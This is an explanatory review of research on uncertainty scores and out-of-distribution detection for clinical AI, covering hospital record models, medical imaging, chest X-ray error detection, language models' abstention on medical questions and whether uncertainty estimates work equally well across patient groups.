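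The two hospitals' detectors often differed in which patients they scored as unusual. For OLVG's patients, scores from OLVG's detector and Maasstad's had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation rose to 0.87 once the researchers removed heart surgery patients. Maasstad doesn't perform heart surgery, so its detector had picked up a real gap in its training data. But the hospital already records each patient's specialty, so a one-line rule could have found the same gap.

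A model could also make poor predictions for a familiar group of patients. OLVG treats many heart surgery patients, and its model predicted that 4.7% of them would return to intensive care or die within seven days, close to the actual 4.3%. For heart surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC, it predicted 8.5% when the true figure was 2.2%. Maasstad's model, which had no heart surgery patients in its training data, predicted 6.0%, which was closer to the true figure.

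*General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (August 2026) describes a method designed to ignore differences that don't matter for the prediction. It starts from a random forest, a collection of decision trees, trained to predict the outcome. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "over 70 and lactate above 4". The method drops one condition at a time and checks whether this changes the outcomes of the patients who fit the rule. If dropping the lactate condition changes the death rate, lactate counts as important. The method leaves out features whose conditions make no difference, which might include the day of the week.

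For a new patient, the method uses the same rules to find the training patients most like her, then measures her average distance to them on the important features only. Irrelevant features therefore cannot hide a real difference or trigger an alarm by themselves. Lu and Ishwaran, who developed the method, report that it does especially well when a shift affects a few chosen features or the way features vary together.

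They also concede that no detector of this type can find a shift that changes patients' outcomes but leaves their records looking the same. Detecting such a shift requires outcome data from the new hospital or further assumptions.

### Scans, slides and photographs

Images are easier in one respect, because the worst mistakes are obvious. Eye clinics, for example, sometimes feed a picture of the outside of the eye, or even a chest X-ray, into software meant for retinal photographs. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines whether a hospital needs a deep network to catch these mistakes. Retinal photographs look so distinctive that simpler methods might be enough, and these would need less computing power and be easier to run on a clinic's own computers.

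In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that detectors did well on some categories of unfamiliar images but failed on images close to the training data. They used chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and tested three categories: images unrelated to the task, images of the right kind that were taken or prepared incorrectly, and images of conditions missing from the training data.

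*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk et al., 2023) reports similar weaknesses in detectors used with software that outlines organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans. The best general-purpose detector had an average FPR@95 of 0.59, and the best one designed for outlining had 0.31, so even the better detector misclassified nearly a third of the scans in one group. A much simpler method that compares only how bright and dark the scans are did slightly better, at 0.25.

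New diseases remain difficult for recent methods too. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines images with text descriptions to find diseases missing from the training data. Its AUROC was 0.91 on slides of bowel tissue (FPR@95 0.38), 0.86 on close-up images of skin lesions (0.56) and 0.73 on a collection covering 40 skin conditions (0.74). Better diagnosis again did not bring better detection. Adding one component of the method on its own raised the accuracy of diagnosis on the 40 skin conditions from 65% to 73%, but the AUROC for detection fell slightly, with both values rounding to 0.70.

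OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark, covers 24 post-hoc detectors and 14 medical image datasets. It separates images that only look different from images with unfamiliar content, because a change of scanner may do no harm. In its results, the detectors that do best on everyday photographs are not reliably the best on medical images.

Canevaro and colleagues ran a comparable test on everyday photographs, in which altered versions of familiar images counted as familiar. Their detector had the best average score for near-OOD images on the larger of two image sets, but that was only 0.63. On the hardest unfamiliar images, several well-known detectors scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate a familiar object in an altered photograph as more unfamiliar than a new object in a clean one.

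*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can flag scanner changes that harm predictions. It splits CT scans of cancer patients by scanner settings, so that a model trains on some settings and is tested on others, for four survival prediction tasks. The change of settings lowers the models' performance, and common detectors designed for classification can miss it.

Detection is difficult partly because most detectors are designed for models that choose between diagnoses. A survival model estimates how a patient's risk changes over time, so it has no highest class probability for a detector to check. Zhao and colleagues offer a simple detector based on the predicted risk as a baseline. A hospital may not need a detector to spot new scanner settings, though, since image files often record them.

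### No detector comes first everywhere

The Amsterdam study alone would make the normalising flow look like the obvious choice, and the flow also separated MIMIC-IV patients from eICU patients perfectly. But when it was trained on heart-unit patients, it scored 0.32, which means it usually rated patients from other wards as more familiar than heart-unit patients. The autoencoder scored 0.79 on the same task.

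The ranking of post-hoc detectors can change with the network they are used on. A detector that measures the distance to a patient's nearest neighbours scored 0.79 at recognising patients from other wards with the transformer, but only 0.58 with the ResNet. At recognising MIMIC-IV patients among those from eICU, it scored higher with the ResNet (0.91) than with the transformer (0.86).

The same thing happens with photographs. In tests reported by Canevaro and colleagues, a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers scored 0.98 at spotting handwritten digits among photographs of 100 kinds of object, but 0.44 at spotting photographs of other objects. Their own detector had the best overall average on that set, but several others did better on the near-OOD images, which are more like the case of a new disease on a familiar ward.

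Detectors based on distance or density are still a safer choice for records than a model's confidence. They can usually detect records from a different database or a value that is wrong by a factor of 100 or more, and they are less likely to rate a corrupted record as safer than a normal one. None of them reliably recognises patients of another sex, age group or ethnicity from their measurements, and results for new diseases depend heavily on how ill the patients are and on the model's training data.

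A hospital that wants a detector has to compare several on its own data. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest starting with the patients whom developers excluded from training, for example because they were too young or had died in the unit, since their records already exist. If there are too few, the hospital can retrain the detector without patients who have a particular disease and test it on them. Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend asking clinicians to review the records with the highest scores and the features responsible. If a detector flags patients mainly because a nurse took their temperature more often than usual, the hospital should not install it, even if its AUROC is good.

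## Do uncertainty scores pick out the wrong predictions?

Even a good detector of unfamiliar patients may do little to find a model's mistakes. A clinician looking at a prediction mainly wants to know whether it is wrong, and methods for determining this are called failure detection. They are hardest to get right at a hospital new to the model.

### Chest X-rays from three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image models, DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Both designs are several years old but still common. The researchers tested the models on 21,834 X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model checked each X-ray for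 up to 12 findings, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model.

A model flags a finding when its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which the researchers had set for each finding on NIH data. Their main confidence score is the distance between the two on the logit scale:

$$|m| = |\operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} t|$$

With a threshold of 20%, a probability of 25% gives a distance of 0.29 and a probability of 90% gives 3.58.

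Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site. Distance from the threshold separated right flags from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.61 to 0.69. The AUROC was no better at the training hospital (0.65 and 0.66 for the two models), so a change of hospital can't be the main reason for the weak result. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, which may explain some of the weakness there. But panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images, and the score did about equally badly on those.

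Hanoi shows what such a score can achieve. DenseNet-121 flagged 1,160 findings there, and 656 of the flags were wrong, a share of 0.566. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half with the largest distances, the share fell to 0.421. In numbers of flags, that works out as follows:

| Flags in Hanoi | Number | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,160 | 656 | 504 | 57% |
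| More confident half | 580 | 244 | 336 | 42% |
| Less confident half | 580 | 412 | 168 | 71% |
| A random half, on average | 580 | 328 | 252 | 57% |

A hospital that discarded the less confident half of the flags would remove 63% of the false ones but also lose a third of the true ones. If a radiologist checked that half instead, she would find one true flag for every two or three false ones. She would still have reason to check the other half, where more than two in five flags are wrong. The gain at the other sites was similar or smaller. Across all sites and both models, keeping only the more confident half lowered the share of false flags by 6 to 14 percentage points.

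The distance did better on findings the models had not flagged, where an error means a missed finding, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84. But missed findings are rare. DenseNet-121 made 34,828 negative decisions in Hanoi, and 985 were wrong. Even with an AUROC of 0.84, and assuming bell-shaped scores, catching 80% of the missed findings would mean rechecking roughly 10,000 decisions.

### Why thresholds transferred badly

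The models' ability to rank patients held up fairly well at the new hospitals. On the eight findings that Stanford had labelled, DenseNet-121's average AUROC was 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. On ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels in Hanoi were cleaner.

The thresholds did much worse. DenseNet-121 caught 42.4% of oedema cases at NIH but only 0.8% (one of 121) at Stanford, where the transformer caught none. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. For both findings, DenseNet-121 still ranked patients well, with AUROCs above 0.82. Sensitivity rose at Stanford for some other findings, such as collapsed lung tissue, where the transformer's went from 49.5% to 70.0%.

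A simple shift in the model's outputs could explain the drop in sensitivity. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the move to a new hospital halves every predicted probability. A patient with oedema drops from 40% to 20%, so the model no longer flags her, although it ranks patients exactly as before. Oedema was much more common in the Stanford images, but this alone cannot explain the drop, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the condition.

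The confidence score can't reveal this fault. The score for the patient with oedema was 10 points above the threshold before and is 10 points below it now, so the model appears about as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. A referral threshold on an uncertainty score can go wrong in the same way. So can a conformal cut-off, which is one reason coverage fell at new hospitals.

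*A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* describes a similar failure. The network correctly classified every image of diabetic retinopathy from its original data but none of 457 from another collection. It gave none of those 457 images a probability of retinopathy above 0.17. The researchers attributed the failure to a colour cast and milder disease in the new images, and correcting the colours restored part of the performance.

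Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a sample of local patients before anyone uses the model. This requires confirmed diagnoses, but it fixes a large, systematic error that warnings about individual patients would not have prevented.

### Heat maps did not help

Software often shows a heat map, also called a saliency map, of the image areas that contributed most to a prediction. The map is meant to help a doctor notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these maps contain information about errors that isn't already in the confidence score.

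The first test was whether the hottest point of each map fell on the abnormality. On a set of Stanford images, it did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it on the abnormality for 88.8% of findings.

They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the ratio is 1.6. DenseNet-121's median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both right and wrong flags.

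Adding this measure of heat-map concentration to a confidence-based error detector never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. In Hanoi, it lowered the AUROC of DenseNet-121's detector by 0.023. The detector had learned from the training hospital's data that, at the same confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, but in Hanoi they were wrong less often. Two other ways of making heat maps gave the same reversal for DenseNet-121, so the choice of method probably didn't cause it.

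This is probably because something inside the chest usually causes a false flag. If a network mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, its heat map will highlight the vessel and look plausible. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps, but a doctor who trusted flags with plausible maps would have trusted most of the false ones too.

### Other scores and other images

Larger comparisons give little reason to expect more sophisticated scores to do better than the distance from a threshold. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine widely used confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat the highest class probability. That comparison used patients similar to those in the training data. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation under realistic shifts, by Steinmetz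 and colleagues, as further evidence that no score consistently beats simple baselines.

Bernhardt and colleagues also found that how well a score did at OOD detection or calibration did not reliably predict how well it found errors. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) illustrates why, using software that outlines organs and tumours. The software did well on some scans from sources unlike its training data, and it failed on several scans of kidney tumours and of COVID-19 patients that resembled that data.

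Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, point out that developers can tackle failures by building a model robust enough to avoid them or by detecting the ones that remain. Detection has proved hard to rely on when the images change, which is when it matters most. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* found that even state-of-the-art networks for diabetic retinopathy, including Bayesian ones, failed at selective prediction under such changes. Most of the methods that Band and colleagues tested similarly lost ranking accuracy on images from India.

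*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reports a much better result for a network that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The network processes each image in six orientations, and a pixel's uncertainty is how much its six predictions vary. This score separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for Monte Carlo dropout. On two outside datasets the AUROC stayed above 0.83, although the tracings got worse. With the best rule for choosing which pixels to defer, deferring a quarter of the pixels removed about 80% of the errors. Rescaling the network's probabilities to improve calibration did not improve deferral.

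Picking out wrong pixels is probably easier than picking out wrong predictions about patients. Most of a retinal photograph is plain background, which the network classifies correctly with low uncertainty, while errors tend to occur at the edges of vessels and along the thinnest ones. A score that only detects edges would therefore get a respectable AUROC. It's also unclear what a clinician would do if a quarter of the pixels in an image were flagged as uncertain, scattered along every vessel.

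### An Alzheimer's model whose doubt rose with its errors

*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) reports an encouraging result for whole patients. Its model predicts whether a person will be cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented at the next visit, and forecasts test scores and brain measurements for five years. The model was developed on data from 2,039 participants in ADNI, a North American research study. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among five versions of the model, each trained on a different random resample of the data.

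They then applied the model without retraining to 300 patients from OASIS-3, a separate collection from Washington University. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three diagnoses, fell from 88.3% to 74.9%. Epistemic uncertainty rose by 21% to 47%, depending on the measurement, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed by at most 9%. De Jong and colleagues concluded that current methods can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. These estimates seem to do better, but they are for forecasts of continuous measurements, and that conclusion was about classification.

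Uncertainty was also higher for wrong predictions, with a correlation of 0.341. The most uncertain 30% of cases contained about 61% of the misclassified ones. Suppose a quarter of the 300 predictions were wrong, which is roughly what the balanced accuracy suggests. The 90 most uncertain predictions would then include about 46 of the 75 errors, and the other 210 would include 29. A specialist who reviewed the 90 would find about half of them wrong, and about 14% of the unreviewed predictions would be wrong. If the scores follow bell curves, these figures imply an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 for failure detection.

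That signal is useful, with some reservations. OASIS-3 lacked six of the model's 28 inputs, all cognitive test scores, and the researchers filled the gaps with ADNI averages, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from missing information rather than different patients. Hariharan and colleagues think the averages may also have kept the uncertainty artificially low. It would also help to know whether the ordinary class probability, which needs one model instead of five, would have found the errors just as well.

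### What might explain the difference

Part of the gap between the Alzheimer's and X-ray results comes from which predictions each study counted. The X-ray figures of 0.61 to 0.69 cover only findings that the models flagged as suspicious, while the Alzheimer's figures cover all predictions, including many easy ones about healthy people. On the X-ray findings that the models did not flag, most of which were also easy, the simple distance score reached 0.70 to 0.84.

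The kinds of error also differ. In OASIS-3, the model confused only neighbouring stages of Alzheimer's disease, so it never called a healthy person demented or the reverse. Many of these errors were presumably close calls, which tend to make five versions of a model disagree. The edge of a blood vessel is also a close call. A false positive on a chest X-ray more often seems to come from something that closely resembles disease, which gives the network strong evidence for the wrong answer. Other versions of the network trained on the same images might well make the same mistake.

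Uncertainty in the Alzheimer's model may also partly reflect the patient's current diagnosis. On ADNI, epistemic uncertainty made up 7% of the total for people who were cognitively normal, 27% for those with mild impairment and 36% for those with dementia. These figures don't fit the study's overall average of about 10%, so the exact size of the difference is doubtful. Mildly impaired patients are hard to predict because some stay stable for years and others decline quickly. If the score mostly identifies these patients, a doctor who knows the diagnosis learns little from it.

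### Language models and clinical advice

Large language models make the problem harder. They accept almost any free-text question, and few users know what their enormous training sets contain, so a hospital can't easily tell which patients are unfamiliar to the model.

How common a subject is may not reliably indicate how well a model knows it. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested language models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties, including five chosen because other tests tend to neglect them. One model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, answered 83% of cardiology questions correctly. It scored higher in four of the five neglected specialties, reaching 93% in clinical psychology, but only 31% in speech and language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. The questions for the neglected specialties came from a different set and may have been easier, but nobody could have predicted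 this pattern from the specialties' names.

If familiarity is so hard to define, it makes more sense to ask directly whether a score tracks errors. Researchers mostly use one of these:

- Stated confidence. After the model has answered, the user shows it the question and its answer and asks how certain it is. The reply is more generated text, and nothing in the method forces "90% certain" to mean right nine times out of ten.
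- Token probability. The software averages the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer. A low value may only mean that the model could have worded the same advice in many ways.
- Agreement among repeated answers. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and checks how often the answers match.
- Explicit abstention. The user tells the model that it may decline to answer.

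### Agreement among repeated answers

Testoni and Calixto compared the first three using ten open models released between 2023 and early 2025. Six were general-purpose models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, two were biomedical versions of Llama, and two, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, were trained to reason step by step. All ten are well behind the best models of late 2026.

To measure agreement, they collected ten answers to each question and calculated the entropy of the options chosen. If a model picks C nine times and A once, the entropy is 0.47. If its answers split four, three, two and one across the four options, the entropy is 1.85, close to the maximum of 2.

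Agreement did best overall at separating right answers from wrong ones and at calibration, and it worked on nearly all the models, including the smallest. Most of the methods that need only one answer did poorly at both. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models. In 2025, Savage and colleagues had also found agreement the best method, using fewer and older models, though it was still not well calibrated. Reasoning models were often the most accurate in the 2026 test, but their uncertainty scores were not consistently better than other models' scores.

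Agreement between answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model has learned an outdated dose, it may give that dose in all ten answers, and the entropy will be zero. The method also takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. Software can easily tell which answers match in an exam with four options, but on a ward it would have to treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same diagnosis and decide whether two treatment plans that differ in one drug agree.

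### Giving the model permission to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues tested whether models become less certain when they lack information they need in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026). They had one language model remove the key details from medical exam questions, as if a patient had not mentioned them. Other models, including GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and open models from the Qwen family, then answered the original and altered questions, with and without an added option to abstain. The researchers measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, which grow when a model spreads its probability over more answers.

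Removing the key details had little effect on uncertainty or abstention. Adding the option to abstain increased both much more, although GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they should have.

Machcha and colleagues see the option to abstain as a way to make models safer. But an extra option also lets the model spread its probability over one more answer, so the sets could grow even if the model is no better at recognizing what is missing. The small effect of removing the details is more worrying, because a doctor who hadn't seen the heart recording would normally be much less sure about a patient's chest pain.

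*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) used a more extreme test. The researchers removed the correct answer from each exam question and added the option "I abstain", which they described to the models as a safety decision with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models rarely chose it, even when they were given only the possible answers without the question. Training on exams may explain some of this, since exams usually don't penalize wrong guesses, but a model used in a hospital would still tend to guess. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) also describes overconfidence when clinical information is missing.

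Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that in his own tests, models gave recommendations for patients in contexts the models had not been trained on with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case.

### Asking for more information

A doctor who is unsure can sensibly ask another question instead of declining to answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three recent models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) a choice between making a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information and handing the case to a clinician. Each of 50 synthetic patients appeared four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their information revealed, which made 200 test cases. The models were not told how much was hidden.

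GPT, Gemini and Qwen behaved differently when given the same information, and at least two of them disagreed in 137 of the 200 cases. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the information. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had everything. Some of the variation may come from settings, since the researchers had turned off GPT's extended reasoning but left the other two models at their defaults.

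For Qwen, Yang and Wu also ran a simpler version in which the model could only diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained in 63 cases. With the three-way choice, Qwen avoided 14 of the 32 errors, by deferring or by reaching the right diagnosis. But it lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses and gained only 15 from the cases in which it had abstained. The reported changes imply totals of 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones, only two fewer errors than in the simpler version. The share of diagnoses that were right fell from 77% to 72%.

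The questions Qwen chose didn't clearly improve its accuracy either. It made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after an answer to its own question and in 57% after an answer to a randomly chosen one, a statistically borderline difference. Of those diagnoses, 65% were right after its own question and 67% after a random one. Choosing its own questions may therefore have led Qwen to make a diagnosis more often, but not more accurately.

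The test used artificial patients and a fixed list of possible diagnoses. The data don't include a judgement of what a doctor should have done at each point, so it's hard to say how many of the 43 lost diagnoses were a real loss. Some may have been lucky guesses, based on a quarter of the information, that a careful doctor would also have declined to make.

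## Are uncertainty estimates equally reliable for all patient groups?

An uncertainty score that works well overall can still fail one group of patients, even if the training data include that group. The detector tests left groups out of training entirely, but more often a group has few members in the training data, or the model performs worse on it for some other reason.

Such a group can suffer in three ways. First, the score may flag its patients too often. Suppose software withholds its answer for 10% of patients in the majority but 30% in a minority group, although its predictions are just as good for both. Patients in the minority wait longer for a specialist, may have extra tests, and lose any benefit from the software. Staff may also learn to ignore flags about them.

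The score may instead fail to flag the group's errors. This is usually more dangerous, because when the model misses a patient's cancer, the prediction looks reliable and nobody has a reason to check it before the patient goes home.

The model's probabilities may also be miscalibrated for the group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a disease and 300 of them have it, so it looks calibrated. But those 300 could include 252 of the 900 majority patients (28%) and 48 of the 100 minority patients (48%). If doctors only treat patients whose predicted risk is above 40%, the minority patients wouldn't be treated. If the model overstated their risk instead, they would get treatment they didn't need.

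Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A hospital could catch more prediction errors for a group by flagging more of that group's predictions, but it would also flag more correct ones.

### How abstention can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that selective prediction often doesn't help the groups a model serves badly, even though those groups have more errors to remove. They report this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) and summarise the paper in a post for the Stanford AI Lab.

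An invented example shows how this can happen. A model predicts correctly for 70 of 100 minority patients. The software withholds its 30 least confident predictions, which include 22 right answers and 8 wrong ones. It still answers for 70 patients and is right about 48 of them, so its accuracy falls from 70% to about 69%. Withholding 30 predictions at random would have removed nine errors on average. Now add 900 majority patients, for whom the score works well:

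| Patients | Accuracy before | Predictions withheld | Wrong ones among them | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 majority | 90% | 90 | 45 | 94% |
| 100 minority | 70% | 30 | 8 | 69% |
| All 1,000 | 88% | 120 | 53 | 92% |

The gap between the groups has grown from 20 to 26 percentage points, and the minority patients are three times as likely to get no answer. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would see only an improvement.

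Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, is a real example. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so many X-rays that show an effusion also show a drain. A model can learn to detect the drain instead of the effusion. Patients who have an effusion but no drain yet most need the diagnosis, but the model will then give them a negative result with high confidence.

Jones and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and on four tasks with ordinary photographs or text. As the software withheld more answers on the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. It never rose by more than ten points until the software answered so rarely that the accuracy estimates became noisy. Accuracy in the worst group also fell on one of the photograph tasks. The researchers had selected the X-rays so that drains and effusions were even more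 closely linked than usual, so the effect is probably smaller in an ordinary hospital.

They explain the pattern with the margin, which is the model's confidence in a prediction, made negative if the prediction is wrong. Withholding doubtful predictions removes the margins near zero on both sides. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve. If the model is right about more than half the group, the curve's centre is above zero, and withholding raises accuracy on the remaining predictions. If it is right about fewer than half, the centre is below zero, and accuracy falls because the most confident predictions are mostly wrong. A group with 40% accuracy would drop to 36% if the software withheld every prediction with a margin within half a standard deviation of zero, and to 32% if it withheld those within one.

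By this reasoning, a group with 70% accuracy should gain from abstention, so the minority group in the table can't have bell-shaped margins. It must include a cluster of confident errors, such as the patients without drains. A hospital can't set a separate threshold for those patients, because it doesn't know which patients without a drain have an effusion until someone diagnoses them.

### Mammograms by race and scanner

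Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, looked for widening gaps using about 108,000 mammograms from 33 clinical sites. Their model rated breast density in four categories rather than looking for cancer. Density matters because dense tissue affects how a radiologist interprets the image. They measured the model's agreement with radiologists using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

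Kappa was 0.647 for white patients and 0.573 for Hispanic patients. Uncertainty based on the highest class probability did not reflect this difference, averaging 0.287 for white patients and 0.285 for Hispanic patients. But the variance across 100 Monte Carlo dropout predictions was about 23% higher for Hispanic patients.

The choice of score also affected what happened when Lu and colleagues withheld the most uncertain cases. The gaps below are average differences in kappa between pairs of racial groups:

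| Cases withheld | Kappa, all patients | Gap with highest class probability | Gap with variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.646 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| 10% | 0.657 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| 25% | 0.682 | 0.059 | 0.047 |

Overall agreement improved, but the racial gap grew. The gap between scanner types rose from 0.064 to 0.082 when uncertainty was measured by the highest class probability, but fell from 0.061 to 0.040 when it was measured by the variance.

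This was an early workshop paper, and its result on race is fragile because some groups were small. Asian patients made up 1.8% of the data and patients in the "other" category 0.7%, which suggests about 140 and 55 people in the test set. Results for small groups vary more by chance, and withholding a quarter of the cases makes the groups smaller still, so the racial gap might have grown somewhat even with a fair uncertainty score. The narrowing of the gap between scanners is more convincing because smaller groups would tend to widen it. Lu and colleagues also found no significant relationship between race and average uncertainty, so their data don't show that the model flagged minority patients too often.

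### Does equal accuracy bring equally good uncertainty?

In the short term, Jones and colleagues recommend starting from a model that is about equally accurate in every group. They trained such models with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the error of the worst-performing group. When groups started with the same accuracy, abstention helped them at roughly the same rate.

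In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) compared an ordinary model with one trained by group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) and one trained on equal numbers of examples from each group. They removed the most uncertain predictions step by step. If the uncertainty scores are trustworthy, this should shrink the performance gap between groups without lowering accuracy. Equal accuracy across groups did not reliably bring this benefit.

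The skin lesion experiment compared patients aged 60 and over with younger ones, using 24,947 images. The ordinary model began with a large accuracy gap between the age groups, but removing uncertain predictions narrowed it. The balanced model began with a smaller gap but was less accurate for both groups, and removing uncertain predictions widened its gap. A clinic might choose the balanced model because it looks fairer, then lose that advantage by adding a threshold for referring uncertain cases. Group DRO improved accuracy for the common diagnoses, but its gap started high and did not close for every diagnosis.

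For outlining brain tumours, the groups were patients with large tumours and patients with small ones. Balancing the groups narrowed the initial gap for the whole tumour, but removing uncertain parts of the image again widened the gap. For predicting scores on Alzheimer's tests, balancing only slightly narrowed the gap between age groups.

The balanced models also had less training data, which may explain some of this. The brain model had 60 training scans instead of 198, and the skin model had about a quarter fewer images. A better comparison would train all the models on the same amount of data. Mehta and colleagues also chose the tumour and Alzheimer's groups because those groups already showed a gap, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They are early evidence that a developer who changes a model to make it fairer should test its uncertainty estimates again.

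### Race, sex and skin tone in newer studies

Most of the newer evidence is about unequal predictions rather than unequal uncertainty, though one can cause the other. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 133 models on more than 700,000 images, including chest X-rays from Stanford and from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data.

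At each of these two hospitals, none of the 117 chest X-ray models had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but many had a significant difference in false positive rates. In Boston, 107 models did, and in the median model the worst-off group had 12 more false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding than the best-off group. At Stanford, 54 models did, and the median difference was six. The results for sex were similar, with no significant differences in AUROC at either hospital but many in false positive rates.

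The models seem to rank patients about equally well in each racial group, but to give some groups higher scores overall. This can cause both unnecessary flags and unflagged errors. Suppose the threshold is 30% and a healthy patient in one group scores 15%. A similar patient in a higher-scoring group might score 28%, which a confidence measure would flag as close to the threshold, or 45%, a false positive that looks fairly confident.

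The AUROC result doesn't prove that the models rank every group equally well. In Boston, the test would usually have missed an AUROC difference smaller than about 0.08. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models.

Lotfinia and colleagues also show that comparing groups can easily mislead. When they combined data from different hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, but none did within a single hospital. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so comparing those groups partly meant comparing the hospitals. Chance alone also produces a gap between the best and worst group. In Boston, the median racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, but they would have expected a gap of 0.046 even if a model performed equally well for every group.

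In studies of skin tone, researchers choose how many groups to compare, and that choice can affect the size of the gap they find. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), using six groups instead of three increased the accuracy gap from 8.1 to 11.2 percentage points for one network and from 5.1 to 11.5 for another. Broad groups probably hide real differences, but comparing more groups also makes an extreme result more likely by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant differences by skin type among three groups, though only 689 of their test images showed the two darkest types.

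Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, propose measuring fairness by the size of conformal sets, since a group that often gets larger sets is harder for the model. They applied this to skin lesion diagnosis, comparing patients by sex, age and ethnicity. The ethnic comparison is hard to interpret because the mostly white group came from a collection with eight possible diagnoses and the Asian group from one with 12. The Asian group could get larger sets just because the model has more diagnoses to choose from.

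### Groups that nobody recorded

A hospital can only compare groups that it can identify from its records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used software to find groups instead. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart, using 223,228 Stanford chest X-rays. They then grouped the images by two things, the model's own predictions and the features that a general-purpose image model extracted from them. The method found 15 groups without using the diagnoses:

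| | Groups defined by recorded attributes | Groups discovered from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |

The accuracy figures exaggerate the difference, because an enlarged heart was much more common in some of the discovered groups than in others. Across all patients, the model had a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 94%. Even if those rates were the same in every group, its accuracy would be 90% in a group where 8% of patients had the condition and 65% in a group where 61% did. Differences in how common the condition was could therefore explain most of the range in the first row.

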